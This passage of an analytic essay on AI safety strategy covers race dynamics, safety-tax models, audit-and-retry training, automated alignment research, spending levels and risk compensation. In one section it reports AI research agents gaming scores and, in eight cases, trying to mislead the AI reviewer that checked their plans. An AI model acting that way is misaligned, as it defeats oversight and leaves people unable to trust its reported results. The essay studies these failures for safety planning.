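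The real chance of a slowdown may be close to that. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that the plan, or something like it, happens. Within that range, the theory is the better project only near the top.

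An unfinished theory could still be useful without a pause. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research to future AI systems, which might finish it quickly. Without such research, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgement about what to study. If these systems had a one-in-ten chance of finishing the theory in time, a pause would need to be only about 7% likely, rather than 17%, to justify starting it.

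### Priorities on each course

| Course | Research that gains most value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close race | Cheap fixes, monitoring and audits for current models | Developers will not wait for methods that take longer than their lead |
| Lead of months | Testing, safety cases and automated safety research | Developers can study the finished system, but have no time for a new approach |
| Pause of several years | Basic alignment theory and slow experiments | Results arrive before the restart and may apply to systems that today's tests cannot assess |
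| Treaty negotiations | Verification | Governments may refuse to stop if they cannot check each other |
| Rival likely to win | Safety methods the rival can copy without gaining capability | The rival's system is the main danger |

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay that has shaped much of Anthropic's safety research, describes a strategy for a developer in a hurry. As Anthropic's alignment blog explains, the developer audits a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If there are signs of misalignment, the developer looks for a rough cause, undoes as much of the training as necessary and tries again. The strategy assumes that a few attempts will probably produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model will very probably be aligned.

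The second assumption depends on how good the audits are. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model and the audits catch 80% of those. If developers keep trying until a model passes, the model they accept still has a 17% chance of being misaligned. If the audits catch 99%, the chance falls to 1%. Improving the audits therefore helps more than making extra attempts with the same audits.

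A developer with a lead of months can also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Research into tests that models can't recognise as tests is especially valuable with this much lead, because the developer has time to act on a bad result.

A long pause would allow more ambitious safety research. In Plan A's scenario, alignment is a science by 2038, with standard procedures for training an honest model and reliable lie detection for AI systems and people, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, still puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at about 15%.

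If the aim is a treaty, work on verification comes first because it makes a pause more likely. Raising the chance of a long pause from 10% to 20% would make the six-year theory a better project than the two-month method. Plan A estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

### The safety tax

The *safety tax* is the speed or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. In a race, it can determine whether anyone uses a safety method.

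Suppose two developers have an even chance of winning a race, and the winner's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Each developer values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0, so the race has an expected value of 0.60 for each. A new method would cut the risk from a developer's own system to 15% but slow its work. Adopting the method alone is worthwhile only if the developer's chance of winning stays above about 44%. It would therefore accept a drop of five percentage points in that chance, but not ten.

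If the method takes away ten points, neither developer adopts it, though both would be better off if both did (0.64 each). A law requiring both to use it would solve the problem. So would research that cut the loss to three points, which needs no agreement. Lowering this loss, the safety tax, therefore matters most when nobody will slow down. During a pause, developers could accept the larger loss.

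A high safety tax can increase the total risk if only careful developers accept it. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* suggests that financial pressure may lead reckless laboratories to reject even convincing safety research, while careful laboratories have leaders whose values help them resist that pressure. Suppose a careful laboratory's system has a 10% risk, a reckless one's has a 30% risk, and each is equally likely to win the race, so the average risk is 20%. If a new method halves the careful laboratory's risk but lowers its chance of winning to 30%, the average rises to 22.5%. If its chance falls only to 45%, the average drops to just under 19%.

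Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the safety tax when developers have to buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's performance, *P*, and safety, *S*, are

*P* = *BX*ₚ^β and *S* = *AX*ₛ^α*P*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power a developer spends on performance and safety. *S* is the odds that its system causes no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its safety and performance work is, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

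If α and β are both 0.5, a developer that uses four times as much computing power on each kind of work doubles its performance. A 20% risk then falls to 15% if θ is 0.5 but rises to 26% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes evenly matched developers less safe when θ is above α/β, which is 1 in this example. Research that lowers θ below that level could therefore make cheaper computing reduce risk instead of increasing it. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model numerically at many parameter values, but did not prove them.

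Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that the usefulness lost to a safety measure helps predict whether the measure is politically feasible, but may not be the main factor. Developers could still reject a measure that slows nobody down if, for example, it exposes trade secrets.

### What automated researchers can speed up

The best evidence that AI could speed up safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

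For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. For each method, they had about 30 minutes on a single chip to train a small open model. The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

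On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but they were often partial. On flattering agreement, for example, the full system closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score in one comparison and 29% in another.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because humans had at most eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

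In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, so the 65% score was not entirely due to the agent's work.

These results suggest that *k* could be high for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Suppose such failures account for 5 percentage points of a 20% risk, and subtler failures that no test detects account for the other 15. Without automation, both parts fall at *k* = 0.1, and the total is 19.3% after four months. If agents raise *k* to 3 for the measurable part alone, the total is 16.3%. Making the agents another ten times faster would lower it only to 14.5%, because almost all the remaining risk would come from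 the subtler failures.

Automation also speeds up a race. If it triples the speed of safety research but brings the dangerous system forward from three years away to nine months away, developers complete 2.25 years' worth of safety work instead of three. Chen and colleagues worry about a similar imbalance. Some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so experiments on them will be slow, while improvements in capability are easier to measure.

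Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that checked its plans. None of the 39 became a final result, though an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have more success.

Honest agents could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Irving, argues that much alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Suppose automated research estimates the risk of launching at 5%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a hidden error and the true risk is 40%. The average risk is then 12%, so a government with a 10% threshold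 would launch by mistake if it relied on the 5% estimate.

### How much to spend

Money could also raise *k*. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of American GDP. This assumes that the money removes the whole 1% risk. If it removed only half, spending 2.5% of GDP would be justified.

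Jones also models how much national income a government should spend on reducing the risk. More spending leaves people with less to consume but improves their chance of survival, by an amount that depends on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if people place no value on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

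The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk varies widely with the assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, summarises several of Jones's results. If the risk over ten years is half as large as in his main case, the best spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the figure is 5.9%. If people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it is 29.5%.

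Actual spending seems to be far below any of these figures. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand, so if the shortfall is measured from the lower figure, actual spending is below $290 million a year. This is a rough claim from a forum post written with the help of AI, and much depends on whether companies' security and monitoring count as safety. But even if actual spending were ten times higher, it would be about 1% of the lower figure.

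Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Ward and Lund could both support an increase, though they would value the results differently. If removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 per person, a method that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $20,000 per person to Ward and $400,000 to Lund.

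How much a government can usefully spend on safety research also depends on the course it takes. In a race with only months left, it can buy computing power but can't train thousands of experienced researchers. Automated researchers make extra money more useful then, mainly for problems where results can be clearly scored. A long pause would give universities and laboratories time to train people for the harder problems.

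### When safer technology restarts a race

Safety research can increase danger if it makes people more willing to take risks, which is called *risk compensation*. Suppose again that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, so two rival governments can sustain mutual restraint only when the risk is above 10%. Both put the risk at 15% and trust each other enough to hold back. Then safety research cuts the risk to 8%. Each government now does better by building even if the other holds back, so both race. The danger from superintelligence rises from zero, when neither was building it, to 8%.

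At an 8% risk, a race leaves both governments worse off than mutual restraint, with an expected value of −0.72*W* each (8% of −9*W*) instead of 0.

A government with no rival does not have this problem. With *V* = 1.25, research that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% leads it to build when it otherwise would not. The chance of extinction from AI rises from zero to 15%, but the government still gains by its own standards, because the expected value rises from 1 to 1.06.

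With two rivals, the effect of the research depends on how likely they were to hold back without it. If restraint at a 15% risk had only a 30% chance of lasting, the average danger was 10.5%, and the research lowers it to 8%. If restraint had a 70% chance of lasting, the average danger was 4.5%, and the research raises it to 8%. To reduce the danger in that case, researchers would have to bring the risk below 4.5%. An enforced agreement avoids this problem because neither side can start building when the technology becomes safer.

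*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds the same effect in a more detailed model. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk, so waiting makes deployment safer but may let the rival win.

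In one example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. The states' choices depend on the chance that an attempt to use their most powerful version causes a disaster:

| Risk per attempt | While one state leads | If the other catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both deploy their most powerful version | Both deploy their most powerful version |
| About 17–20% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits | Both deploy their most powerful version |
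| Above about 20% | Both wait | Both deploy a weaker version |

Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead the states to switch from the most cautious behaviour in the table to the most reckless. Further cuts would reduce the danger, because the states would already be taking every risk they could.

The effect depends on certain conditions. Stafford and colleagues prove it for evenly matched states when the weaker version of the technology is moderately effective and fairly safe, and find it numerically when one state leads. They assume that the rivals settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available. If losing is much worse, states deploy dangerous versions anyway, so safety research is more likely to help. Fear of losing matters here but not in the simpler game, because the technology keeps improving while the states wait.

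Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making the weaker version of AI safer, so that states have less reason to use the dangerous one. But withholding a small improvement is a mistake if both sides are already racing, because they will build AI without it.

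Subsidising one careful developer can also backfire. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a moderate subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces overall safety, partly because the rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy can make disaster extremely unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This holds only if the favoured developer cares only about winning. If it also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on going faster.

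### Finding out how large the risk is

Some research helps people judge the danger without making any system safer. For a single government, the value of such research depends on whether it could change the decision to build. Suppose the government thinks Ward's 2% and Lund's 40% are equally likely to be right. With *V* = 1.25, the average risk of 21% is just above the threshold, so the government does not build. If research could show for certain who was right, the government would build only if Ward was, and its expected value would rise from 1 to 1.11.

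An imperfect study could also help. If it had an 80% chance of identifying the right estimate, the expected value would be about 1.07. If that chance were below about 53%, the study would be useless, because the government would refuse to build regardless of the result. Even perfect evidence would not change the decision if *V* were 1.01 or 2, because Ward and Lund agree on what to do at each of those values.

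Evidence about *k* may be just as useful. Under Bostrom's first timing rule, a government that accepts Lund's 40% should launch at once if *k* is 0.01, but wait about seven years if *k* is 0.1. An experiment showing whether safety improvements persist in much stronger models could therefore change the timing without changing anyone's estimate of today's risk. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

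With two rivals, better evidence can make both worse off. Suppose each government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 28%, an average of 15%, and both hold back. If research then shows that the risk is 2%, they race, and each has an expected value of −0.18*W*. If it shows that the risk is 28%, they still hold back. The research therefore leaves them worse off on average, even though its findings are correct.

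The result is different if they are already racing. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, an average of 8%. Without further evidence, they keep racing, at an expected value of −0.72*W*. If research shows that the risk is 15%, they can stop, provided they trust each other. If it shows that the risk is 1%, they continue, at an expected value of only −0.09*W*. On average, the research raises the expected value to about −0.05*W*. In late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government was holding back, so better evidence about the danger could do more good than harm.

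Voluntary restraint would be possible only if the evidence persuaded the less worried government. In the example where Ward and Lund advise rival governments, raising Ward's estimate from 2% to 12% would put both above the 10% crossover, while raising Lund's from 40% to 60% would change nothing. Even then, Ward's government would need to be 81% confident that the other would hold back, so the research would work better alongside an agreement that each side could check.

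The evidence also has to be public or easy to reproduce, since a government may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow down its research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to Plan A, favours open AI research partly because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Publishing experiments that reveal dangers would help both sides reach the same estimate of the risk. But publishing the methods behind more capable systems could help a laggard catch up, so a government that wants a stable pause has reason to share evidence of danger before it shares those methods.
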